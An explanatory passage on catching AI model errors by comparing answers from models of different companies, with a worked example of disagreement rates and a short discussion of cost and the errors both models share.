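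Using several companies' models helps only when their errors differ. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. As in the earlier example, the second is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The models then disagree on 12% of all questions, and the first is wrong in 7 of every 12 disagreements. A provider could send these disagreements to human checkers and find 70% of the first model's errors. An app that offers several models could show the disagreements to its users.

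Each check requires a second answer, so running it on every question could nearly double the cost. Running it only on the most common questions would be much cheaper. But the check misses errors that both models make.
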